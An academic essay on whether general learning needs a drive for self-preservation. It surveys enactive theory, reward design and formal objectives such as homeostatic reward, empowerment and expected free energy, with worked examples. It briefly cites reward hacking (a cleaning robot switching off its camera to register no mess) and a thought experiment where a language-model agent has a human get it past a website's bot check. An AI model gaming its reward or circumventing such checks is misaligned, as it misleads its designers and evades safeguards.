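Until recently, the only general learners were animals, and every animal has to keep itself alive. A crow or a child learns about food, danger, neighbours and tools, and the motives for this learning seem to come from the need to survive. According to the argument from life, a machine without that need might lack whatever keeps an animal learning.

### From survival to motivation

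Minai (2025) gives a version of the argument in *Bounded Alignment*. Minai treats animals, and humans in particular, as the only existing example of general intelligence, and describes their motives as a hierarchy. A few basic drives form the root, and self-preservation is prominent among them. Narrower drives, such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance, grow out of these, and in humans the hierarchy extends to creativity, ambition and a wish for approval. Minai claims that an agent without curiosity, a sense of self-preservation and a motivation to learn could not succeed in a complex and dangerous world.

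Part of this conclusion follows from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment *on its own behalf* in almost any situation. A machine that exploited its environment only for its owners would not qualify, however much it learned. Minai also lists thirteen attributes that a useful robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need. They include self-motivation and lifelong learning but not self-preservation, though Minai says the list is incomplete. Minai describes the hierarchy but reports no test of whether curiosity grows out of self-preservation or exists alongside it.

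Researchers in the enactive tradition, which explains the mind through the activity of living bodies, have tried to explain why survival would produce motives. In "Life after Kant" (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela argued that an organism continually produces its own parts and falls apart if it stops. Because its existence is precarious, things around it can be good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, has value only in relation to an organism that needs it, such as a bacterium. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the same point by comparing a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. Ezequiel Di Paolo later added that self-production alone separates only the living from the dead. For some conditions to be better than others, an organism must also detect that it is heading toward danger and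 act to avoid it, as a bacterium does when it changes direction because food is getting scarcer.

Even if value begins with self-maintenance, that is as true of bacteria and plants as of apes. A plant short of water sends its roots deeper and doesn't need to learn about much else. Self-maintenance therefore can't distinguish the few general learners from the rest of life. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps a large brain, a long childhood or a varied habitat.

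In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings to options, and that these "somatic markers" eliminate most options before deliberation begins. He described a patient with damage to the front of the brain who spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. In Damasio's theory, the feelings belong to the system that keeps the body's internal state within safe limits, so rationality depends on homeostasis. The case is good evidence that reasoning stalls when nothing marks one option as better, but weaker evidence that the marking has to come from survival, since the patient's body was still regulating itself. He had lost the link between feeling and choice, and a machine might get such a link from a value other than survival.

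Horibe and Yoshida use the argument to propose a design for a machine. They object that designers of curious agents write in a rule such as "novelty is good", so the agent's goals are never fully its own. Their "mortal agent" would have homeostasis as its only built-in motivation. Its recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, would receive signals from the outside world, the agent's own movements and its internal state. Earlier work on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn by training on many related tasks, found that such networks can learn to behave as if they contained a model of their environment, without being programmed with one. Horibe and Yoshida hypothesise that a network trained to keep its body in balance would develop curiosity and a world model in the same way. They report no experiment with the full design.

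One reason for doubt is that homeostasis aims at a state of rest. A. Harry Klopf, whose ideas influenced early reinforcement learning, argued that advanced organisms try to maximise some internal quantities and that homeostasis is only a subgoal. Barto illustrates the difference by comparing someone looking for a particular web page, who stops on finding it, with someone looking for the best-tasting wine, who in principle has to try them all. He thinks that systems with open-ended capacities need the second kind of search. Horibe and Yoshida could reply that a body in a changing world never stays in balance for long, and that an agent prepares for the next disturbance by learning about its surroundings. The amount it learns would then depend on how varied the disturbances are, so a mortal agent with steady warmth and power might learn very little.

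*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) makes the stronger claim that only living systems have any motivation of their own. An ordinary computer suppresses random fluctuations in its hardware because they would corrupt the program. In living things, Kiefer argues, such fluctuations are the source of action, and the structure of the body channels them. Kiefer compares life to a fire. Someone has to lay the logs, but once the fire is burning, it draws in its own air and grows without further help. Kiefer holds that desire and value require "mortal computation", in which the software is lost when its hardware fails, whereas an ordinary digital program can move to another machine.

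Kiefer takes reward hacking, where a system raises its reward in a way its designer did not intend, as a sign that such motivation is absent. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess. But creatures with motives of their own do similar things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the examples of teachers who teach to the test and animals that eat sweet but poisonous fruit. Kiefer also says that knowing, remembering and perceiving are relatively easy to implement in digital systems, and that desire is the hard part. If that is right, a machine could keep acquiring knowledge without being motivated in Kiefer's sense. Kiefer does not make persistence the ultimate value either, and denies that the essence of agency is self-preservation above all else, at least for a narrow notion of the self.

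### Survival as one hard goal among others

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that even if every intelligent agent so far has had a living body, it does not follow that intelligence requires one. They describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a physical world that keeps changing. On this view, survival made animals intelligent because it was too hard to achieve without intelligence, and a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also produce intelligence.

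Their example is a thought experiment about a language model that can browse the internet, write its own tools and ask a cooperative human for help, such as getting past a website's check for bots. The human asks it to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes and small software tools, compare what each kind of work earns, and do more of whatever pays best. The task would give it a reason to learn about markets, customers and programming that has nothing to do with its own survival.

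The logical point is sound, though the example is less demanding than survival. Once the agent has made the money, it has no further reason to learn, whereas an animal that eats today will be hungry tomorrow. A goal that replaced survival would have to be hard and ongoing, like providing a family's dinners for ten years. Ma and Narayanan also define intelligence by motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. They regard creating new goals autonomously as a human trait that intelligence does not require. Horibe and Yoshida think that ability is what needs explaining, so the two papers partly address different questions.

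Ma and Narayanan broadly agree with *Reward Is Enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception, memory and some understanding of the people who make the mess. If the hypothesis is true, a learner needs neither self-persistence as an ultimate value nor a separate bonus for curiosity, because both can be means of maximising one demanding reward.

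Ma and Narayanan add that the reward must be grounded, meaning connected to something of real use outside the system's own symbols. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected that a single number can't account for some aspects of biological intelligence, in which an organism pursues several objectives that may conflict. They argued that designers should represent those objectives separately. The hypothesis also leaves open which reward will work for a particular learner. Simulations of foraging animals show that a reward can describe the intended result exactly and still teach a limited learner almost nothing.

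### What evolution selects for and what animals pursue

In other animals, as in humans, motives differ from evolution's criterion, though the argument from life tends to treat the two as the same. Natural selection favors survival only so far as it helps an animal leave descendants. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver, spawn and die. An animal looks for food, warmth and company, and it can do so with no idea what they are for.

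Curiosity could still be a by-product of bodily needs if animals learned during their lives that exploring leads to food. The psychologist Clark Hull held a theory of this kind, tracing all behaviour to needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through learned associations. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, review the evidence that turned most psychologists against it. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate it with being fed. Learned associations also fade when the original reward stops following, but exploring keeps its appeal.

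The evidence suggests that animals evolved a motive to explore because exploring helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. This counts against the idea that each animal derives curiosity from its own need to stay alive. It is less of a problem for Horibe and Yoshida, because their network would train in many situations before testing. If that training works as evolution did, an agent could finish it already inclined to explore. Homeostasis would then explain how the agent became curious, but it would not be the agent's reason for exploring on a particular occasion.

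Building a value in also saves the time it takes to work out a behaviour from its purpose, which is the advantage Land saw in enjoying food for its own sake. Likewise, parents who love their children look after them without first calculating how many descendants they will have. The drawback is that the enjoyment remains when circumstances change. People surrounded by cheap fatty food go on liking it after it has stopped being good for them, and others can profit by selling it to them.

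*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a simulation in which each agent inherits a reward function that guides its learning. Agents that maintain their energy live longer and have more children, so energy determines which reward functions spread through the population. Each agent learns to obtain whatever its own function rewards, which can include moving about as well as eating.

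### The best reward to build in

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked why people want anything besides descendants, if descendants are what counts in evolution. They answered that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about how many descendants it has, but an agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate things such as eating and sex.

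Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a problem that a computer can search. They start with a learner, a range of environments it might be born into and a fitness function F, which gives a score to a whole lifetime h. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where E is the average over environments and chance, and h is the life the learner leads when r is its reward. The learner tries to obtain r and never sees F. One candidate for r is a fitness-based reward, which pays the learner exactly when its fitness goes up. The question is whether a different reward would produce a fitter learner.

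In their first simulation, fitness depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Food and water were in different corners of a small grid. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, although drinking did not directly increase fitness. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty and was best when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04. Agents that were too averse to thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

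A second simulation, which Singh and colleagues describe more fully, tested whether rewarding something like play could be useful. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with barriers and two boxes. The boxes could be in any two of the four corners and stayed there for the agent's whole life. The agent could move, open a box or eat. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on that step, before the box opened fully and the food escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

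The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on whether the boxes were open but not on the agent's location. The agent therefore had to learn its own way around. In one condition, it lived for 10,000 steps and there was always food in closed boxes. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. These were the best rewards in the second condition:

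| Agent's situation | Best reward found | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, in any other situation | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward was slightly higher for a hungry agent whenever it opened a box, even an empty one. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it was ready when the food appeared. An agent with the fitness-based reward had no reason to prefer opening boxes during that time, and had to learn after step 10,000 that they led to food. It then tended to wait near one box until the box closed. The first agent's route was usually better, because walking to the other box took less than the ten steps an open box needed on average to close. The best reward produced more meals in both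 conditions, averaged over 200 environments.

The best reward was certain to do at least as well as the fitness-based ones, because the researchers chose it from a set that included them, so the informative result is which reward won. The search found a reward that encouraged agents to handle boxes, although nobody had specified that play was useful. But slightly more encouragement would have been harmful. Agents with some of the other rewards kept both boxes open for even longer and didn't take the time to eat.

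A third simulation produced a much larger difference. A bird searched for worms on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird could not see it until it got there. The bird planned ahead using a model that it learned from experience, but the model could not represent which corridors it had already checked. Its reward was

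0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards doing something it has not done recently. Over 10,000 steps, a bird with these weights ate an average of 409 worms and a bird that moved at random ate 61. A bird whose only reward was eating worms averaged 1.1, because it usually got stuck expecting a worm where it had found one before.

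Eating worms was the entire fitness function, so the third bird's reward matched the goal exactly. This is awkward for a simple reading of *Reward Is Enough*. Its defenders can answer that they have more powerful learners in mind, and Singh, who worked on both that paper and the bird experiments, presumably sees no contradiction. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found some support for that answer in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They let the bird see the whole grid and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the bird acted at random, whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, it could always foresee reaching the worm, and no reward did better than one for worms alone. Between those extremes, the extra reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

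When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, a bird that kept track of the places it had checked ate more than a bird with the novelty reward, about 0.115 worms per step compared with 0.075. They conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

A household robot will always have limits of this kind, since a house full of people is far more complicated than nine squares. If its manufacturer wants it to last ten years, a reward for lasting may not be the best one to install, and the robot might last longer if it were also rewarded for opening cupboards. The same applies if the manufacturer wants good dinners. This weakens the case for making any ultimate criterion the learner's only value, but it supports a modest form of the built-in claim, since the useful values in these simulations were present from the start. The simulations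 don't directly test self-persistence. Fitness was a count of meals, none of the agents could starve, and each grid contained only a few things to learn.

### One origin, many values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, describes what evolution has built into animals as a collection of "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. These selectors reject bad actions in place of natural selection, before the actions kill the animal or keep it from reproducing. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Pain stops a movement that is damaging the body, and an animal that can imagine walking into a thorn bush avoids both the injury and the pain. Selectors that evolved later tend to be more abstract and to respond to more distant consequences, but the older ones continue to operate. Hormones, immune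 responses, fear, attachment and curiosity all act as selectors.

According to the paper, no part of this system combines everything into a single utility. Each selector handles its own part of the problem on its own timescale, and when selectors conflict in a human brain, the result resembles a discussion among interested parties. The paper also argues that a complete utility function is impossible, drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's description of success as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. The possible combinations of those variables multiply so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all.

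This is a conceptual argument, and part of it is open to a reply from decision theory. If an animal's choices are consistent, an observer can describe them with a utility even if the animal never calculates one. Singh and colleagues' agents, for example, behaved much like creatures with two values, although a single number combined their interest in food with their interest in boxes. Showing that animals have no overall ranking would require finding inconsistent trade-offs that no single ranking could reproduce. The paper says that values often conflict, but it does not measure such trade-offs.

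The paper still traces all the selectors to one drive, the organism's tendency to maintain and reproduce itself. A defender of the self-persistence claim could call that drive the ultimate value and the selectors its instruments. But as far as anyone can tell, a rat that crosses an electrified grid to see what is on the other side does not do so because it aims to stay alive. Survival and reproduction explain why rats have their motives, but those motives can guide a rat without a higher value. Animals are therefore a plausible but unproven case of broad learning with many built-in values and no ultimate one.

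Living organisms can't show whether a learner could keep learning across domains without valuing its own survival. Every living animal descends from ancestors that survived and bred, so there is no animal without that history for comparison. The closest substitute is an animal whose needs someone else meets, such as Harlow's puzzle-solving monkeys. They show that curiosity can operate without the prospect of food, but they inherited that curiosity from ancestors that had to find their own food.

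## Ways to write self-persistence as a learning objective

An engineer who wants a household robot to value its own persistence has to express that value in a form a learning algorithm can use. Researchers have proposed several formulas. In some, the robot pursues persistence directly. In others, it pursues something else, such as keeping its options open, and stays in working order because a broken robot has no options.

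### Alive or dead

The simplest reward function for self-persistence gives a robot 1 for every step on which it still works and 0 once it has stopped for good. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) explains why a single learner can hardly use this signal. A working robot has received 1 at every step, whether it parked beside the charger or at the top of the stairs. The reward changes only after a breakdown, when the robot can no longer learn. Without prior knowledge, the robot can't predict a breakdown either, because it has never experienced one. The paper concludes that only the evolution of many agents could optimise this value, because a population carries on when its members die.

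Most simulations avoid the problem by bringing the agent back. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary reinforcement learning program resets the agent and its world when the agent reaches a terminal state. The agent keeps what it has learned, so it can learn about stairs by falling down them a thousand times. The paper reserves the word "mortal" for agents that face states they can't recover from and that no reset can undo. A manufacturer could still train a robot in simulation and then sell it as a mortal one, or pool the records of broken robots from many households. Each new robot would then start with knowledge gained when other robots, real or simulated, broke.

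Potapov and colleagues describe nature's solution as a set of warning signals. Pain signals that an animal is getting closer to death, and pleasure that it is moving away. These signals are useful but crude, since an animal sometimes has to endure pain or refuse pleasure to stay alive. A designer can build in curiosity as another such signal. The more basic worry for Potapov and colleagues is that all such signals motivate an agent to maximise the signals rather than to survive.

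### The chance of surviving

A designer can make the warning more exact by giving the robot an estimate of how likely it is to survive the next step. Small differences in this probability compound over many steps. If the robot has a 1% risk of breaking down permanently at each step, its chance of lasting 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. Halving the risk raises that chance to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 60.6%.

Survival chances multiply, whereas reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gets from one to the other by taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

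reward at step t = log P(alive at step t + 1 | situation at step t).

If each step carries a 1% risk, the reward per step is ln 0.99, or about −0.01. Over a hundred steps the rewards add up to −1.005, and e^(−1.005) equals the 36.6% chance of surviving all of them. Unlike the plain survival signal, this reward is informative on every step. A robot gets a lower reward at the top of the stairs than beside the charger, even if it has never fallen.

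The two objectives differ slightly when the robot is unsure what risks it will meet. Yoshida shows that maximising the expected sum of these logarithms maximises a *lower bound* on the logarithm of the survival chance. Suppose the robot can cross the yard by two routes. Its chance of surviving the first is 50% in any weather. Its chance on the second is 95% if the ground is dry and 15% if it is icy, and the robot thinks dry and icy ground are equally likely. The second route is safer overall, at 55%, but its average logarithm is −0.97, compared with −0.69 for the first. A robot with Yoshida's reward therefore takes the first route, which avoids the 15% case but lowers its overall chance of survival.

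A larger difficulty is that Yoshida assumes the agent or its body already knows the survival probability. In the small test world, an agent with battery level E survives the next step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and the probability halves if the agent has eaten a harmful object. Survival is therefore certain at a charge of 60%, but its probability falls to 67% at a charge of 40% and to 20% when the battery is full. Nobody would get those figures by studying batteries. The logarithm of the formula is −(E − 60)²/1000, a penalty for straying from a charge of 60, so the agent's survival objective is really to stay near a battery level that the designer chose. The designer now faces Potapov's problem instead of the learner, and has to know how dangerous each situation is.

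In a later paper, *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (2018), Yoshida presents the same objective as a restatement of the purpose of Ashby's "homeostats", learning machines that stabilised a few essential variables by searching at random through their own settings. This random search worked only on a small scale.

### Drives and set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the set points and don't need a probability of death. Each internal quantity i has a current level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ*, its set point. The drive combines the deviations into one number:

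D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it.

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises as a deficit grows. Take n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal whose energy is 6 units below its set point and whose water is 2 units below. Its drive is √(6⁴ + 2⁴) = 36.2. Two units of food reduce this to √(4⁴ + 2⁴) = 16.5, which earns a reward of about 19.7. Two units of water reduce it only to 36, which earns about 0.2. If the deficits swap, so do the values:

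| Energy below set point | Water below set point | Reward for 2 units of food | Reward for 2 units of water |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 2 | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 19.7 |
| 0 | 2 | −1.7 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the animal has eaten enough. More food would take it past its set point, so the reward is negative. The same drink gives twenty times as much reward as in the first row, although the animal is no thirstier, because severe hunger no longer reduces the reward for relieving mild thirst. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect to people not playing chess on an empty stomach.

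This formula states the shared-context argument mathematically, with one quantity determining the value of several goods. A robot could use the same formula with battery charge and motor temperature in place of energy and water. The learning algorithm also assigns value to whatever predicts a reward, so the robot could learn to value a key that gives it access to a charger.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts the future. The proof is short. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, … for the drive after each step. The total discounted reward is

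(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so if γ is below 1, the total can increase only if the discounted sum of later drives falls. If γ equals 1, that sum drops out, and every route back to the set point gives the same total. For example, a robot whose drive is 10 can charge at once and bring the drive to 0, or let the drive rise to 20 before charging. Without discounting, the second plan gives −10 + 20 = 10, the same as the first. With γ = 0.9, it gives −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8, so the robot charges at once. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the same algebra works for an endless path if the drive stays within some limit.

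The agent provably protects its closeness to the set points, which is not necessarily the same as survival. Self-persistence enters the objective through the choice of quantities, their ideal levels, and n and m. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set these for animals. A robot's designer has to set them, and if the designer leaves out gripper wear, a robot with ruined grippers can have a drive of zero. The agent also needs accurate estimates of how an outcome will affect its body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals make these estimates from taste and smell, which would explain why animals seek out saccharin although it contains no calories. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could make a similar mistake.

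The formula partly answers Potapov, since a growing deficit lowers the reward long before it kills the agent. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began knowing nothing, 30 units from its set point. In a million trials it never strayed further than 40 units. An agent that moves at random is unlikely to take many steps away from the set point in a row, and each time it returns to a place, it has already learned that going outward from there is punishing. This works because each action changes the internal state by only one unit, whereas a robot in perfect condition can be destroyed by its first fall downstairs.

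### Keeping options open

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Write A for a sequence of actions, O for the observation that follows, and H for entropy, a measure of variety or uncertainty in bits. Then

empowerment = the maximum over ways of choosing A of [H(O) − H(O | A)].

The first term is the variety of things the agent could observe. The second subtracts the variety the agent doesn't control, which is what remains once it has chosen its actions. If the robot can, within the next minute, reliably reach any of eight places that it can tell apart, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it is shut in the larder and can choose between only two places, its empowerment is 1 bit. An untuned television in the hall would add nothing, because the picture varies in the same way whatever the robot does.

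An agent with a flat battery has zero empowerment, because every action leads to the same result. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid breaking down, even without a reward for survival. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) presents empowerment as a natural measure of value for tasks that require an agent to keep a system "alive", such as balancing a pole. Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment to researchers in the enactive tradition, who want a machine's values to come from its own body rather than from a designer's reward.

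Empowerment also falls before anything fatal happens. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat death as the extreme case of irreversibility, which comes in degrees. Taking the lid off a jar is easy to undo, breaking the jar is much harder, and a terminal state is impossible for the agent to undo. A robot that loses one gripper can no longer do many things, but it survives to learn from the loss. The researchers argue that an agent that tries to keep its options open for a long time would need a detailed causal model of itself and its surroundings, which would also help it in unfamiliar conditions. They outline a framework for testing this but don't report a test.

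In their account, persistence is the agent's fundamental drive and empowerment is a way to serve it. If a designer makes empowerment the objective itself, persistence becomes a means to empowerment, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose one plan is certain to leave the robot with 3 bits of empowerment, while another has a three-in-four chance of leaving it with 5 bits and a one-in-four chance of destroying it. A robot that maximises expected empowerment will choose the risky plan, because its average is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 bits. A robot that valued its persistence above everything would choose the safe one.

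It also matters how far ahead the robot looks when it measures its options. If its battery lasts six hours and it looks one minute ahead, it detects no loss of options until the battery is almost flat. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions to choose from, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps.

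The maximum occupancy principle rewards agents for *using* their options. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares it with empowerment and gives the value of a situation as

V = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(action | situation) + β H(next situation | situation, action))],

where α and β are weights. The agent tries to spend its life taking as many different paths of actions and situations as it can. If it has four equally likely actions at every step and only the variety of actions counts, each step is worth 2 bits. With γ = 0.9, an endless life is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits, whereas an agent that dies after its next action gets only 2. It therefore looks for food and avoids cliffs so that it can keep moving. Proponents of the principle take this to reverse the usual explanation of curiosity. Animals do not explore in order to get rewards; they need food and safety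 in order to go on exploring.

Neither measure includes knowledge. A robot with high empowerment could stand in the hall for years without using any of its eight options. One that maximises the variety of its actions could wander at random, and would have a reason to learn only where its movements might endanger its ability to move later.

### Expected free energy

Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts so as to make its observations fit its model of the world. That model includes a probability P(o) for each observation o, which is high for whatever the agent is built to prefer. For a plan π,

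G(π) = E[−log P(o)] − expected information gain,

and the agent favours plans with a low G. The first term is how surprising the agent's observations are likely to be by the standard of its preferences. The second is how much the observations would teach it about hidden features of the world.

Suppose the robot's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to observing a charged battery and 0.1 to observing a nearly flat one. The robot can charge, or it can go to the garage to find out which of two equally likely shelves the generator is on, gaining ln 2 = 0.69 units of information. It has no preference about what it sees on the shelves, so those observations don't affect the comparison between plans. Lower scores are better. If the battery is low, charging scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The trip has a 50% chance of leaving the battery nearly flat and scores 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51, so the robot charges. If the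 battery is full, the trip carries no risk and scores 0.11 − 0.69 = −0.58, so the robot goes to the garage.

The formula has one term for the agent's needs and one for exploration, so it produces an agent that sees to its needs first and explores when those needs are not pressing. Self-persistence follows from P(o), which must already favour the observations a robot in good condition would make. Keramati and Gutkin note the close relation to their own theory, in which the drive can equal −log of the probability of being in a given bodily state. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) explores specifying less in advance by having an agent that minimises surprise learn which signals to treat as conditions of its continued existence. The danger is that a robot raised in one room could come to treat staying there as such a condition.

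### Where the self comes in

Kiefer argues that empowerment, expected free energy and maximum occupancy are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent seeks as much variety as it can within some limit. Empowerment limits the agent to variety it can control, while expected free energy limits it to variety that fits its model, including its preferences. Maximum occupancy appears to have no limit, and its proponents claim that seeking variety is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour and the avoidance of death.

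Kiefer thinks they have assumed an unstated limit. Their simulations represent death as a state with zero entropy for the rest of time. Physically, death is close to the opposite, because the boundary between the organism and its surroundings breaks down and its matter can take many more arrangements than before. Similarly, the parts of a smashed robot can be arranged in far more ways than those of a working one. An agent that simply maximised the entropy of the whole system should therefore favour death. It avoids death in the simulations because the programmer has divided the world into the agent's actions and everything else, and has stipulated that the actions stop at death. In some of the experiments β is zero, so only the variety of actions counts and the agent avoids death entirely because of this division.

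A defender of maximum occupancy could reply that every theory of decision-making starts by separating an agent from its environment, and that this is a small assumption. That seems a fair defence of the simulations, but the defender would be conceding that the will to survive doesn't follow from variety alone. Someone has to decide whose variety counts, and for a machine the answer may not be obvious.

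Kiefer's paper treats exploratory behaviour as at least as fundamental to agency as the pursuit of useful outcomes, and suggests that each supports the other. It doesn't conclude that exploration is merely a means to persistence.

### An agent without reward

Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, describes a "Self-Preserving Agent" that receives no reward at all. It has internal quantities that change over time, and if it fails to carry out plans that maintain them, it becomes trapped in a state it can't leave. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, developed the theory further. They replace the reward function with two others. One, f_g, gives the probability that an action achieves a goal, and the other, f_c, gives the probability that it breaks no constraint. The agent's best chance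 of reaching the goal from situation x is

κ(x) = max over actions a of [f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c · E[κ(x′)]],

where x′ is the next situation. The first part is the chance of succeeding now without a violation, and the second is the chance of carrying on unharmed and succeeding later. If the household robot needs three moves to reach the generator, and each carries a 5% risk of a fall, then κ = 0.95³, or about 86%.

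Their main example is a honey badger that has to take honey and flowers to a friend on the other side of a mountain range. It must drink from a lake to avoid dying, and it needs a key that lies beside a sleeping bear. The badger has to fetch the key before the honey, because the smell of honey would wake the bear. The best plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint, such as by letting the badger die of thirst, with probability 0.7. An ordinary value function would merge successes and failures into a single total, from which nobody could recover the two probabilities.

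So far, the agent can pursue goals but has no reason to prefer one to another. Ringstrom's answer is to choose the plan that most increases the agent's empowerment. The value of the key, for instance, is

empowerment with the key − empowerment without it.

The agent measures its options in whole tasks, such as "get to the lake", instead of single steps, so it can look much further ahead. Ringstrom and Schrater found that the key's value was positive only near the door when they calculated it in single steps, looking three steps ahead, but positive across the whole map when they calculated it in tasks. Self-persistence follows as it does for ordinary empowerment, because a dead badger can't complete any tasks.

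The agent has an ultimate value in the sense used here, although it has no reward signal. It ranks its goals by gains in empowerment, and it stays alive for the sake of its future options. The theory is attractive for open-ended learning because new knowledge creates new value. If a robot learns how to start the generator, the garage key immediately becomes worth more to it, and another robot with different skills would value the key differently. But gains in empowerment depend on the agent's model of the world. A freeze-dryer not yet in the model adds no options, so the robot has no reason to investigate it until it has learned something about it some other way. The designer also has to supply the badger's need for water, its death state and the constraints.

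### When the learner is satisfied

One objection to homeostasis as an objective is that it aims at a state of rest, so a satisfied agent would have no reason to learn. Keramati and Gutkin's reward makes this objection precise. At the set point, the drive is zero and can't fall further, so no action can earn a positive reward. In their simulations, thirsty agents learn which key delivers water, then stop pressing it once they have drunk enough.

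Defenders can answer that the agent's needs don't stay satisfied. Christov-Moore and colleagues define an embodied agent partly by its constant drift towards terminal states, which it must keep spending energy to avoid. This guarantees that the agent will keep acting, but not that it will keep learning. A robot whose battery runs down every evening has to return to the charger each time, but it can learn the way in a day. Because the need returns in the same form, a habit is then enough to meet it. As with Horibe and Yoshida's mortal agent, the robot has more to learn only if its surroundings keep changing.

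Anticipation is a stronger reply. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had moved away from their set point to prepare for a disturbance that didn't come. An agent with a homeostatic reward can learn to do the same, since it minimises future deviations as well as present ones. Even a fully charged robot may therefore have a reason to learn about things that could affect its charge later, such as the weather.

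The strength of that reason depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9 per day and the next storm is 30 days away, the robot gives the storm 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the weight it would give to one today. With γ at 0.99, it gives the storm 74%. The proof that homeostatic reward keeps the body stable requires γ to be below 1, but an agent with a γ far below 1 will do little to prepare for future events.

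Survival probability has no set point unless the designer builds one in, and real machines are never perfectly safe, so there is always some risk left to reduce. But the returns shrink as the risk falls. A robot that cuts its risk per step from 1% to 0.5% adds 24 percentage points to its chance of lasting 100 steps. Cutting the risk from 0.01% to 0.005% adds only half a point over 100 steps, though it adds 24 points over 10,000. An agent that values persistence therefore keeps a strong reason to learn only if it looks very far ahead and lives in a world where knowledge still reduces its risks.

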